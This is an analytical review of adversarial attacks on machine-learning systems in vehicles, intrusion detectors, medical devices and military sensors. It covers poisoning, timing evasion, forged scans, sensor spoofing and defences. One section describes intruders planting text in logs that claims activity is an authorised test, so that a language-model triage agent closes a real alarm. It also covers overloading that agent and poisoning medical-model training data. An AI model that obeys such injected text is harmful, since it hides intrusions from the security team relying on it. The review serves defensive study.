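Training can help driving models handle ordinary disturbances. Lambertenghi and colleagues retrained their simple end-to-end steering model on distorted images and tested it with mud on the windscreen, raindrops, low sun and a wet road. The retrained model completed all 12 drives, while the original completed one. Nobody was trying to defeat the retrained model, so these results are little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker.

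### Closed software and vehicle rules

Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the attacks failed because of a better detector, memory of previously detected signs, or something else, because the cars' software is closed. For the same reason, they could not explain why one car's stop-sign recognition was weaker than academic models.

The researchers informed the makers of all four cars and agreed not to reveal which model was which. They report no explanation or fix from any of the companies, including the maker of the vulnerable car.

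The sample is also small. The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. To get that figure, they included five brands, one of which they did not test, and treated one model as typical of its whole brand. Without the untested brand, the estimate falls to between 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. They also judged success by the dashboard display, so they did not measure whether a car or its driver would have failed to stop.

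Vehicle rules do little to fill these gaps. UN Regulation No. 155, in force since 2021, requires a carmaker to run an approved cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each type of vehicle and test its protections. The European Union has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024, but the United States does not use UN vehicle regulations. The regulation's list of threats mainly covers servers, communication links, software updates and external connections. An attack using a sticker on a road sign involves none of these, and it is unclear how far a carmaker must plan for one.

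ISO/SAE 21434 describes how engineers should manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note in their taxonomy that ISO/PAS 8800 and the American standard ANSI/UL 4600 both stress the link between a model's errors and the failure of the whole vehicle. That emphasis is right, but these standards mainly cover how companies should manage risk and argue that a vehicle is safe. They set no maximum success rate for attacks that use altered signs or false LiDAR echoes, and a carmaker can follow them without publishing how its cars perform under attack.

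## Intrusion detection: studies on recorded and live network traffic

Intrusion detection systems face attackers every day, whereas few drivers will ever pass a sign that someone has altered to fool their car. Intruders change their methods when a detector catches them, and some can test their methods beforehand. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) noted in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that anyone with access to a widely used detector can check in advance whether an intrusion will get past other copies of it. Machine learning usually assumes that new data will resemble the training data, and intruders have a strong incentive to break that assumption.

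### From packets to alarms

Computers exchange data in small units called packets. A detector groups packets with the same addresses, port numbers and protocol into a flow. It then calculates a feature vector for each flow, which is a list of numbers such as the number of packets, the total bytes and the average time between packets. Many detectors do this separately for each short period, called a window.

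A classifier trains on labelled examples of normal traffic and known attacks, and works best on attacks similar to those examples. An anomaly detector trains only on normal traffic and raises an alarm when new traffic differs too much from it. It can catch new kinds of attack, but it also flags harmless traffic that is unfamiliar.

Many anomaly detectors are autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input and then try to reconstruct it. They reconstruct unfamiliar traffic badly, so the detector raises an alarm when

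‖*x* − *x̂*‖ > *τ*

where *x* is the feature vector, *x̂* the reconstruction and *τ* a threshold. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, describe a detector with *τ* set at a level that 95% of normal training examples stay below. About one normal example in 20 would then trigger an alarm.

### Burying the analysts

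Even a much lower false-alarm rate causes trouble, because nearly all traffic is harmless. If a network has *b* harmless events and *m* malicious ones, and the detector flags a share *q* of the harmless events and a share *d* of the malicious ones, then

share of alarms that are real = *m*·*d* / (*m*·*d* + *b*·*q*)

Suppose that 100 of a million daily events are malicious and the detector flags 90 of them.

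| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8.3% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 5% | about 50,000 | 90 | 0.2% |

If the analysts can check 1,100 alarms a day, they can check every alarm at the 0.1% rate. At 1%, they can check only about one in nine, and if they choose at random they will find about 10 of the 90 real intrusions. An attacker who raises the rate from 0.1% to 1% therefore hides most intrusions from the analysts without evading the detector.

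Alert flooding doesn't require any knowledge of the model, because the attacker can send harmless traffic that imitates well-known attacks. Grouping similar alarms into one case helps, since 9,000 alarms from one source then take little more time to review than one. The attacker has to vary the source and type of the decoys to get around this grouping.

### The 2006 taxonomy and allergy attacks

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems in three ways, using an intrusion detector as their running example. An attack can compromise integrity or availability, it can be targeted or indiscriminate, and it can be causative (changing what the model learns) or exploratory (probing the finished model). They noted that administrators may switch off a detector if an attack makes it produce too many errors. This remains one of the most useful ideas in the paper because later research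 has concentrated on evasion.

Chung and Mok (2006) described a related attack in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*. Some defences against computer worms generated their own filters. They collected suspicious traffic, looked for a recurring string of bytes, and blocked everything that contained it. In an allergy attack, the attacker sends fake worm traffic containing a string that is common in legitimate requests, and the defence then blocks legitimate users.

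### Shifting what counts as normal

Many anomaly detectors retrain regularly on recent traffic because networks change, which gives an attacker repeated chances to poison them. Barreno and colleagues calculated how much effort poisoning takes against a simplified detector that accepts any point within a distance *R* of the average of its training data, then adds each accepted point to that data. The attacker places points at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the intrusion they want to hide.

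If the detector has *n* points so far, one more point at the edge moves the average by *R*/(*n* + 1). Added together, *M* malicious points move a detector that began with *N* points by at most *R*·ln(1 + *M*/*N*). To move it by *D* times its radius, the attacker therefore needs

*M* ≥ *N*·(*eᴰ* − 1)

With 10,000 original points, a shift of one radius takes at least 17,183 malicious points, and a shift of three radii at least 190,856. This rapid growth is reassuring, but it depends on the detector keeping all its old data. A detector that retrains only on last week's traffic is much easier to shift.

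In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector based on principal component analysis (PCA). They used traffic from Abilene, a US research network with 12 main sites, recorded every five minutes for six months in 2004. PCA finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, such as the daily rise and fall. The detector treated four such patterns as normal and raised an alarm when they left too much traffic unexplained.

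The imagined attacker planned to send a denial-of-service flood along one route through the network. Beforehand, they added junk traffic to that route to make its volume more variable, so that the detector would learn to treat large swings there as normal. The detector missed 3.67% of floods without the junk traffic, and 28% after a week in which junk traffic raised the average traffic on the route's links by 10%. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) had reported a preliminary figure of 24% for the poisoned detector in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*.

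An attacker could increase the junk traffic gradually, a method the researchers called "boiling frog" poisoning. When traffic on the poisoned links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. With 15% weekly growth, it missed more than 70%. Before each retraining, the detector discarded anything it found anomalous, but at the slower growth rates this removed only about 5% of the junk.

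Rubinstein and colleagues tested the gradual attack on simulated traffic because the real traffic changed too much for the detector to work consistently from one week to the next. They argue that a failure under easy, stable conditions is strong evidence of a flaw. That is reasonable, but the need for simulated traffic also suggests that the detector was unreliable on this network even without an attacker.

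Their defence replaced the standard deviation, which PCA uses to measure variation, with the median absolute deviation. This is the median distance of the readings from their median. For the readings 9, 10, 10, 11 and 12, the median absolute deviation is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 1,000, the median absolute deviation is still 1, but the standard deviation rises to about 443. Poisoning had little effect on the resulting detector, which was about as accurate as the original when there was no poisoning. The protection would fail if the attacker controlled more than half of the readings.

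A defender can also look for the drift that poisoning causes. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* found that this can reveal an attack but makes the detector perform somewhat worse. Barreno and colleagues suggested testing the detector on a set of known intrusions after each retraining. They called their proposals speculative, but this test takes little work and would catch any poisoning that hides a known intrusion.

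### Why packets are harder to alter than features

A real attacker trying to evade a trained detector can change only the packets, whereas a theoretical attack can change any number in the detector's feature vector. One change to the packets usually alters several features. For example, a flow with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes must have an average packet size of 500 bytes. A feature vector that gives the average as 300 but leaves the other two numbers unchanged describes traffic that cannot exist.

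The altered traffic must also still carry out the attack. A password-guessing attack that makes one guess a day may evade any detector, but it will almost never find the password. In *Evasion Attack and Defense on Machine Learning Models in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Wang, Ko and colleagues (2023) distinguish functional attributes, such as the protocol, from those an attacker can change freely, such as the number of acknowledgement packets.

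Bunzel and Siwakoti found that saving an attack as real packets can undo it. They altered the gaps between packets to fool an autoencoder used as an intrusion detector, and the attack worked on the values in memory. But a packet file stores times in whole microseconds, and those times must move forward. When the researchers saved the altered traffic and read it back, the detector's scores returned almost to their original values.

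### One experiment on features, one on packets

*PLAA* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to find changes that made malicious traffic look normal. To avoid impossible feature vectors, it altered a description of each packet (its header length, content length, flags and timing) and then calculated the flow's features from the altered descriptions. The program could lengthen packets but not shorten them, and it was penalized for departing from the original traffic rate.

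A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, originally detected 97.8% of malicious flows in password-guessing traffic from the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. After the changes, it detected 10.9%, and five other models detected between 6.6% and 12.7%.

The researchers did not send the altered traffic over a network. In the password-guessing flows that fooled the random forest, the traffic rate differed from the original by 66% on average, and You and colleagues suggest that slowing this kind of attack helps it evade detection. An attacker may therefore have to guess passwords much more slowly. The program also learned from the detector's confidence scores over thousands of rounds, and few intruders could obtain those scores from a detector inside someone else's network.

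In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) changed only the timing of recorded packets, so that some fell into a neighbouring window, then recalculated every feature from the packets. The attacker only needs to control when their own packets leave, and needs no contact with the detector. The table shows how many of the malicious windows each detector originally caught were missed after the largest timing change tested.

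| Recorded attack (dataset) | Neural network | Random forest | XGBoost (another tree method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware (ToN-IoT) | 40.7% | 6.1% | 5.6% |
| Remote access by malware (ToN-IoT) | 23.5% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Password guessing (ToN-IoT) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Distributed denial of service (ToN-IoT) | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Reconnaissance (DataSense) | 61.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Distributed denial of service (DataSense) | 96.3% | 86.7% | 84.5% |

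The same method worked almost every time on one kind of recorded attack and almost never on another. The two denial-of-service rows differ so much partly because the DataSense attacks tie up a server by slowly holding connections open instead of flooding it. This leaves only a few packets in each window, and moving them can empty the window completely. An empty window counts as a missed one in these figures, but the detector may still catch the packets in the next window, so the last row probably overstates the danger.

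The neural network did worst on most types of attack, but it was also less accurate to begin with, so Ennaji and colleagues treat the ranking of detectors as only suggestive.

They also tested an attack that edits features directly and repeatedly queries the detector. On the malware traffic, it succeeded more often than the timing attack, but it needed 29,120 queries, which a defender could notice. An arithmetic check flagged roughly 44% to 67% of the windows from the feature-editing and random-noise attacks as impossible, compared with 2.6% to 15.1% for the timing attack on the malware traffic. The timing attack's windows should all have been possible, because the researchers calculated their features from actual packets. The check therefore seems to reject some valid traffic, and its figures for the other attacks are probably also too high.

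This experiment is better evidence than PLAA of what an intruder could do, but weaker evidence than a live attack would be. The researchers changed the times in a recording, so they could not test whether the intrusion would still work or how the victim's computers would respond.

### Defences against evasion

A check for unusual packet timing caught more of the attack as the timing changes grew. Of the altered malware traffic, 92.2% passed this check at the smallest change and 34.3% at the largest. An attacker therefore has to choose between a weak effect and a high risk of discovery.

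Bunzel and Siwakoti tested two additional detectors that look for tampering with packet timing:

| Detector | What it checks | Altered windows caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual localisation | Whether the autoencoder's errors are concentrated in the timing data | 99.7% | 2 in 39,058 |
| Perturbation consistency | Whether a second autoencoder, trained only on timing, finds the gaps unusual | 98.6% | 1 in 1,342 |

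The first detector would raise about 51 false alarms per million windows, and the second about 745. Both rates are low, but they come from a single dataset of household devices. For port scans involving one smart light bulb, the first detector caught only 28% of the altered windows.

The first detector also examined attacks in the computer's memory, in a form that nobody could send over a network. The second examined saved packets, in which the attack had already lost most of its effect. Neither detector was tested against an attacker who knew about it, and an attacker who altered something other than timing might avoid both.

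### Language models that sort alarms

A security team can have a language-model agent review each alarm first. The agent reads the related logs, decides whether the alarm matters, and passes the serious ones to a person. This could largely offset the effect of alert flooding. If an agent dismissed 95% of the 10,000 false alarms in the earlier example and wrongly dismissed 5% of the 90 real ones, the analysts would receive about 585 alarms, about 85 of them real.

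Logs contain text that outsiders choose, such as the user names in failed logins and the web addresses that visitors request. An intruder could use this text to say that the activity is an authorised test and that the alarm should be closed. An agent that believes the text or follows it as an instruction would dismiss a real alarm. The painted signs that mislead drones work the same way.

An intruder could also try to overload the agent's computing capacity. The puzzles that provoke long reasoning made models write about 16 times as much as simple questions did. If text in a log had a similar effect, and the intruder also raised the number of alarms tenfold, the agent would need 160 times its usual computing capacity. Limiting the work per alarm would contain this load. When the agent reaches the limit, it should pass the alarm to a person, because closing unfinished cases would give intruders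 an easy way to hide.

Checking a random sample of dismissed alarms would reveal little about the agent's mistakes. In the example above, the agent dismisses about 9,500 alarms, of which four or five are real, so a sample of 200 would usually contain no real ones. Planting known intrusions among the alarms, some with misleading text in their logs, would measure the agent's mistakes far more efficiently.

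### Are the datasets good enough?

Many studies reuse the same public datasets, some of them very old. You et al. used NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of a 1999 competition dataset built from traffic simulated in 1998. A detector's score on it is weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a modern network, where most traffic is encrypted and the common attacks are different.

Benchmark scores can also mislead when attacks make up a much larger share of the test set than of real traffic. You and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall of about 98% for their random forest on CIC-IDS2017. Those scores are consistent with a test set in which half of the flows were malicious. They imply a false-alarm rate of 1.4% to 1.8%, depending on which class the paper counts as positive. On the network with a million daily events and 100 intrusions, the detector would raise 14,000 to 18,000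 false alarms a day. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real, so it could be useless in practice even if no one attacked it.

Some categories are also too small to give reliable results. Ennaji and colleagues had only about 16 suitable flows for one type of attack, and they advise caution about those results.

Researchers have good reasons to use shared recordings for comparing attacks. Real traffic contains private information, so few organisations will publish it, and nobody can label every flow in it correctly. Shared recordings also make different teams' methods easier to compare, and using two unrelated datasets, as Ennaji and colleagues did, shows which results depend on the recording. However, these reasons don't justify treating the scores as forecasts of results on live networks.

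Another criticism is that real intruders rarely calculate gradients. The phishing pages that evaded a commercial detector, for example, used cropped and blurred images. Ennaji and colleagues cite research that reaches a similar conclusion, because intruders can rarely read or change a detector's feature vector. This is a strong objection to studies that assume such access, but a much weaker one to studies of alert flooding, gradual poisoning or changes in timing, none of which requires a gradient. An earlier attack, TANTRA, imitated the timing of normal traffic and evaded three detectors 99.99% of the time on average. It needed a recording of the target network's normal traffic but no access to the detector.

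You et al. left fast denial-of-service floods out of their experiments because a flood can succeed even if the detector flags it immediately, so the attacker has no need to evade detection.

The evidence closest to live use comes from industrial test sites, where detectors monitor physical readings as well as network traffic. Ennaji and colleagues describe one study in which attackers concealed their actions in real time by falsifying some sensor readings. In another, on a water-treatment system, attackers needed to control an average of 2.87 of the 12 monitored sensors to hide an attack. Both attacks require control of the sensors, and an intruder with that access can already do serious damage. Putting a few sensors on a separate connection would make the deception harder, because the attacker would have to falsify those readings too.

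## Medical devices: experiments, regulators' files and hospital outages

Medical devices also depend on sensors and networks that somebody else may control, and their errors can affect a patient directly. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 1,016 devices with machine learning that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by December 2024. About three-quarters work with radiological images.

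These devices fail in different ways. Software that reads images advises a clinician, who can overrule it. A heart monitor raises alarms, and if it fails to raise one, perhaps nobody looks at the patient. A closed-loop device, such as an insulin pump that sets its own dose, acts on a mistake before anyone checks it.

### Scans with cancer added or removed

The best-known experiment on medical images, *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019), altered three-dimensional lung scans to deceive both doctors and software. The researchers trained one neural network to fill in a blanked-out piece of lung and a second to tell the result from real tissue, and each improved by competing with the other. A version trained on tumours adds cancer to a scan, and one trained on scans without large growths removes it. The first network also receives the surrounding tissue, so the new piece joins up with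 the patient's own anatomy.

Three radiologists and a prize-winning screening program then read 80 scans. Ten showed real cancer and 10 were healthy. The researchers had added cancer to another 30 and removed it from the last 30. They did not tell the radiologists that any scans had been altered. The table shows how many of the altered scans deceived each reader.

| Reader | Cancer added (of 30) | Cancer removed (of 30) |
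|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with 2 years' experience | 29 | 28 |
| Radiologist with 5 years' experience | 30 | 27 |
| Radiologist with 7 years' experience | 30 | 26 |
| Screening software | 30 | 26 |

The paper's introduction gives the software's error rate on altered scans as 100%, but the detailed results show that the software still found cancer in four patients.

The radiologists then read 20 more scans, knowing that some were fake. The additions still deceived them 60% to 70% of the time and the removals 87% to 90%. These are ranges because the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures. With only five scans of each kind, neither set is precise.

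Unlike these forgeries, adversarial examples usually change an image too little to mislead a person. An independent reading by a radiologist is therefore a good safeguard against adversarial examples but a poor one against forgeries.

With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues connected a small computer between its CT scanner and its network to test whether an attacker could reach the scans. They intercepted a scan of a medical dummy, which the system had sent unencrypted. Encryption would make interception harder, but a better remedy is for the scanner to attach a digital signature to each scan, so that any later change is detectable. The standard file format already allows signatures, but the researchers had never seen a hospital system use them. A signature gives no protection if the attacker controls the scanner.

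### Heart traces in software and on hardware

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a line. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, attacked a neural network that sorts ECGs into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise. Standard attacks left square steps in the line that no heart would produce. The researchers smoothed each change over neighbouring points, and the network misclassified 74% of the test ECGs it had originally classified correctly.

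Two specialists compared 250 altered traces with the originals and judged that, on average, 246.5 still showed the same diagnosis. When asked which trace in a pair was altered, they were right 62% of the time, compared with 95% for traces altered by the standard attack and the 50% expected from guessing.

Han and colleagues knew the network's internals and edited the recordings directly. In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) tried a more realistic attack, using a device that added a false signal to a sensor's readings as they came in. The attacker cannot predict the next heartbeat or time the signal exactly, so the researchers optimised one short signal to work on any beat and at any position, using the same averaging method as the designers of the printed turtle. The signal also had to survive the filters that clean up an ECG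 and be too weak for the software to count as an extra heartbeat.

In software, the attack made the classifier output the chosen type of abnormal beat up to 65.4% of the time. On hardware, it worked in only three to five of 40 attempts over two minutes (7.5% to 12.5%). If a monitor raised an alarm only after three abnormal beats in a row, and the attempts were independent, the attack would trigger it about 0.2% of the time even at the higher rate. Hiding a real rhythm problem would probably be harder still, because the attacker would have to change nearly every abnormal beat.

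An attacker might also interfere with a sensor without touching it, because radio waves can induce false voltages in an implanted device's wires. In *Ghost Talk*, Foo Kune and colleagues (2013) used radio waves to make pacemakers stop pacing and defibrillators deliver shocks. The attacks worked from up to one or two metres away in open air, but only from about 5 centimetres when the devices were in salt water, which imitates the body better. The devices did not use machine learning, but a model that relied on the same sensor would receive the same false signal.

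### Glucose readings and insulin doses

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin to lower their blood glucose, but too much can cause a coma or death. A simple rule for correcting high glucose is

dose = (*G* − *G*₀) / *s*

where *G* is the measured or predicted glucose level, *G*₀ the target, and *s* the drop that one unit of insulin causes. Suppose the target is 110 milligrams per decilitre and one unit lowers glucose by 50. If the true level is 90, the person needs no correction. If a false reading makes the software predict 290, it recommends 3.6 units, enough to lower glucose by 180, which is twice what the person has. As *GlucOS* (2024) points out, nobody can take insulin back out of the body.

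In *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025), Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues used eight weeks of records from 12 patients to simulate an attacker who intercepts the wireless link from a glucose sensor and replaces its readings with higher but physically possible ones. They targeted a published prediction model because companies keep theirs secret. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024), which introduced the experiment, used the same model as a stand-in for a commercial diabetes adviser.

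The results depended heavily on the patient. The attack turned normal predictions into high ones in up to 100% of fasting cases and 97.9% of after-meal cases for some patients, but only 67.4% and 44.2% for others. The least vulnerable patients tended to have more normal readings to begin with.

Elnawawy and colleagues used this difference to improve detectors that look for unusual readings. Training on only the three least vulnerable patients, instead of all 12, raised the share of attacks that one detector caught by 27.5%. Another detector caught every attack with either training set. The researchers prioritized catching attacks over avoiding false alarms, arguing that a loss of service does less harm than a wrong dose. That is true of an interruption of a few minutes, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours. A pump that rejects a reading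 therefore needs a safe fallback, such as a modest fixed dose and a warning to the user.

Losing data can also lead to a wrong dose. *KnowSafe* (2023), which ran 17,640 simulations of faults and attacks on 20 virtual patients, classes a frozen sensor reading as an availability attack. If the controller treats the old reading as current, it keeps dosing for a glucose level that may have changed. A timestamp on each reading would expose a simple version of this attack.

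*GlucOS* goes further and assumes that the learned model itself may be malicious. Its designers even consider an attacker who serves the victim food with a calculated amount of carbohydrate, without touching the equipment. Assuming a malicious model is sensible because it leads to protection that doesn't depend on recognising the attack. For example, separate software can limit the total dose over several hours, whatever the model outputs.

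None of these experiments gave insulin to a person. Mitra and colleagues noted that the automated insulin pumps on sale in 2025 did not use machine learning, but expected future versions to. For now, the glucose attacks apply mainly to apps that recommend a dose, which the patient can still refuse.

### False text in a medical language model

Clinicians and patients also ask questions of language models, which may have learned from false medical claims on the web. Alber and colleagues planted such claims in the Pile, a popular training dataset, and published their results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to NYU Langone, the New York hospital group where the team works, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm.

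The measured effect was modest. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them. The models' scores on standard tests did not change, so a hospital that chose a model by those scores would not have noticed the increase.

In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, about two and a half times the length of the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to teach models to produce gibberish. They found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data, which suggests that 0.001% is not a fixed threshold.

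Alber and colleagues' defence checks each medical claim in the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The review reports an F1 score of 85.7%, and the two figures together imply that about one in five flagged passages was harmless. Checking answers is more practical than having experts read the training data, which *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls prohibitively expensive. But a knowledge graph needs constant updating, and it cannot confirm true claims that are too new to be in it.

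*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that, for models that retrieve documents or act as agents, instructions hidden in a web page or clinical note are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. This seems right, since an attacker can plant an instruction in one patient's notes today but may wait months for poisoned text to reach a new model.

### Why an attacker would bother

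Someone who can alter a hospital's scans can usually also delete them, encrypt them for ransom or change the written report. None of these alternatives requires machine learning, and ransomware is known to make money. This is a strong objection to treating altered scans as a likely form of sabotage.

It is weaker against fraud, because a fraudster needs the system to keep working and the evidence to look genuine. Mirsky and colleagues describe a person who adds a small brain haemorrhage to their own scan to claim on an insurance policy. Cruder forgery may not be good enough. When the researchers used software to paste real tumours into 10 healthy scans, a radiologist who knew to look for fakes identified all 10.

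Ono and colleagues list others who might profit from a false ECG, including patients who want to avoid the cost of treatment, hospital staff who want to bill for unnecessary procedures, and manufacturers who conspire with them. These people already have access to the equipment, so network security would not stop them. But it is simpler for a patient to put the monitor on somebody else, or for a dishonest doctor to write a false diagnosis.

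Extortion is another possible motive. An attacker could alter a few scans and demand payment to reveal which ones. The hospital could not trust any of its scans until it had checked them, so an attack on the integrity of a few would make all of them unavailable in the meantime.

Another reply to the objection is that an attacker may be able to reach a cheap accessory in the supply chain but not the hospital's files. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAMD* that patients or hospitals often connect medical software to glucose meters, cameras and phones from several other companies. The software's maker may not know which products they will choose, let alone what security flaws those products have.

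Their tool searches public databases for flaws in such accessories and uses a language model to work out how each flaw could feed false data to the AI. They applied it to five devices on the US market, including an insulin adviser, a program that detects eye disease and a camera-based monitor of vital signs. The attack scenarios scored 95.3% for accuracy, but another language model did the scoring. Only 63.2% of the flaws the tool retrieved were relevant. Nobody carried out the attacks, but the results give manufacturers a useful list of things to check.

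### What the FDA asks for and what it has on file

The current US guidance is the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which replaced a version from June 2025. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider the whole system around a device, including hospital networks, other devices and update servers. It also asks them to model threats, assess third-party software and test the device's security before applying to sell it. The guidance is not binding, but US law requires makers of connected devices to plan for newly discovered flaws and to list the software components they use.

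Guidance specific to AI is less settled. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) was still a draft in July 2026. According to Mitra and colleagues, it covers data poisoning and inputs designed to evade a model. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final and covers plans in which a manufacturer and the regulator agree in advance on certain future changes to a device's AI. Such a plan could speed up repairs after an attack, but if it allows retraining on new data, poisoned data could also enter the model that way.

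Mitra and colleagues found more than 1,460 adverse events from 2015 to 2024 in the FDA's records that involved devices with machine learning. About 92% were malfunctions and 7.8% were injuries. Among the reports that named a problem, the most common was poor image quality, with 421 reports, followed by false negatives, with 103. In one report from 2024, a heart monitor's AI classified an episode of atrial fibrillation as a false alarm.

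They traced none of these recalls or injuries to an attack on a device's AI. The recalls they describe in detail had ordinary causes, such as an app that recorded glucose readings twice. Two insulin pump recalls involved security flaws, but the flaws were in wireless connections, not in AI. One recall affected more than 90,000 users of remote controls, and the other affected more than 64,000 pumps whose settings a stranger nearby might have been able to change.

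This is good evidence that such attacks were not a common cause of reported harm up to April 2025, when the data end, but weak evidence that none happened. Nearly 300 reports list no device problem, and staff who missed a tumour on an altered scan would probably record a misdiagnosis, if they discovered the error. Finding an attack would require the original scan or sensor data, which is another reason for devices to sign and keep that data.

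### What losing hospital computers costs patients

Hospitals have much more experience of losing their computers altogether. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023) linked ransomware attacks on US hospitals to patient records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. About three in 100 Medicare inpatients normally die in hospital, but among those already there when an attack began, about four in 100 died. The researchers estimate that the attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021.

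A ransomware attack on one hospital can also disrupt others nearby. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff and colleagues, 2023) examines two emergency departments in San Diego while ransomware disrupted a neighbouring hospital group. Compared with the weeks before the attack, the number of suspected strokes they handled rose from 59 to 102, and the median wait rose from 21 to 31 minutes.

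Individual deaths are much harder to attribute. The FDA's guidance cites a 2020 attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. One woman died after an ambulance had to take her to a more distant hospital, but prosecutors concluded that the delay had not caused her death.

One extra death per 100 inpatients is probably far too high an estimate for the loss of a single AI tool. Ransomware can block access to patient records, laboratory results and scans at once. If only the software that reads scans fails, the radiologist still has the scans. The harm would be closer to that of a full outage if the hospital had come to rely on the software and no longer had enough radiologists to read scans without it.

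Outage studies also can't measure the harm an integrity attack would cause. Staff know when their computers are down and can switch to paper or send patients elsewhere, but they would have no reason to do so if a device kept running and gave plausible wrong answers. A person whose insulin app fails at home would not appear in these hospital figures unless they were admitted.

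## Defence systems: feasibility studies and battlefield reports

Armed forces always face opponents who study their software in order to defeat it, whereas hospitals seldom do. Armed forces use machine learning to sort surveillance images, recognise targets (such as telling a tank from a lorry) and guide drones that have lost their radio link. Yu and Chopra explain in *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, written for the US Army's engineers, that image sorting is needed because sensors now collect more data than analysts can triage unaided.

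| Task | Deception | Denial |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting surveillance images | The software misses a real target, or flags so many false ones that analysts cannot check them | Smoke hides the ground, or jamming stops the images from arriving |
| Recognising targets | The software labels a decoy as a missile launcher, or a military vehicle as a civilian one | A laser dazzles the camera |
| Guiding a drone without a radio link | The drone follows a decoy | Smoke or darkness leaves the camera nothing to follow |

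Missed targets are harder to catch than false alarms. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) describes an arrangement in which software passes its detections to an operator, who rejects the false alarms but never sees the objects that the software missed.

### RAND's study of hiding from sensors

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US research institute RAND, examines how easily an enemy could use such attacks in war. In its scenario, the US military searches for one valuable enemy asset using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted speech. Software analyses all three, and people review only what it flags.

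The researchers assumed that the enemy could change only the physical scene or the transmitted signal. An enemy inside US networks could alter the data directly, but could also do greater damage in other ways. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against probably most adversarial attacks.

| Sensor | Test | Result |
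|---|---|---|
| Camera | Printed patches on and near a Jeep, filmed by a drone from up to 400 feet (122 metres) | Some effect at about 100 feet (30 metres), none from higher up |
| Imaging radar | Simulated metal reflectors, 1 foot (30 centimetres) wide, on vehicles | The detector's score fell from 57% to 32%, then recovered to 56% after retraining |
| Intercepted speech | Adversarial noise added to Mandarin recordings | Correct identification of the speaker fell from 82% to 70% |

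The radar score is mean average precision, which falls when a detector misses objects, mislabels them or reports false ones.

In the speech test, crude methods reduced accuracy more than the adversarial one. Ordinary static cut correct speaker identification to 56%, and a lower sampling rate cut it to 32%. This supports RAND's argument that an enemy often has simpler options, but the comparison was slightly unfair because the adversarial noise came from a method designed to fool transcription software, not software that identifies speakers.

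Even the partial success at 100 feet did not hide the Jeep, which the detector registered as two objects instead of one. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that they could not find a single frame from the drone test in which the patches worked as intended.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch would have to be at least as big as a football field to work at the much greater distances of real surveillance aircraft. They also calculate that a patch that worked in 99% of frames would still fail about once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second, which is often enough for software to track a vehicle. The real gaps between failures could be much longer, because successive frames are not independent.

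The study concludes that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to US military applications than academic research implies, mainly because the enemy needs to know a lot about the software and the attacks are impractical to carry out.

RAND's evidence for the first reason is weak. In a test on small pictures of everyday objects, a white-box attack cut a classifier's accuracy from 73% to 8%, but a black-box attack cut it to 18%. The researchers suggest that the pictures were so alike that an attacker could easily train a similar model. A real enemy might find this harder, but the test does not show that they would.

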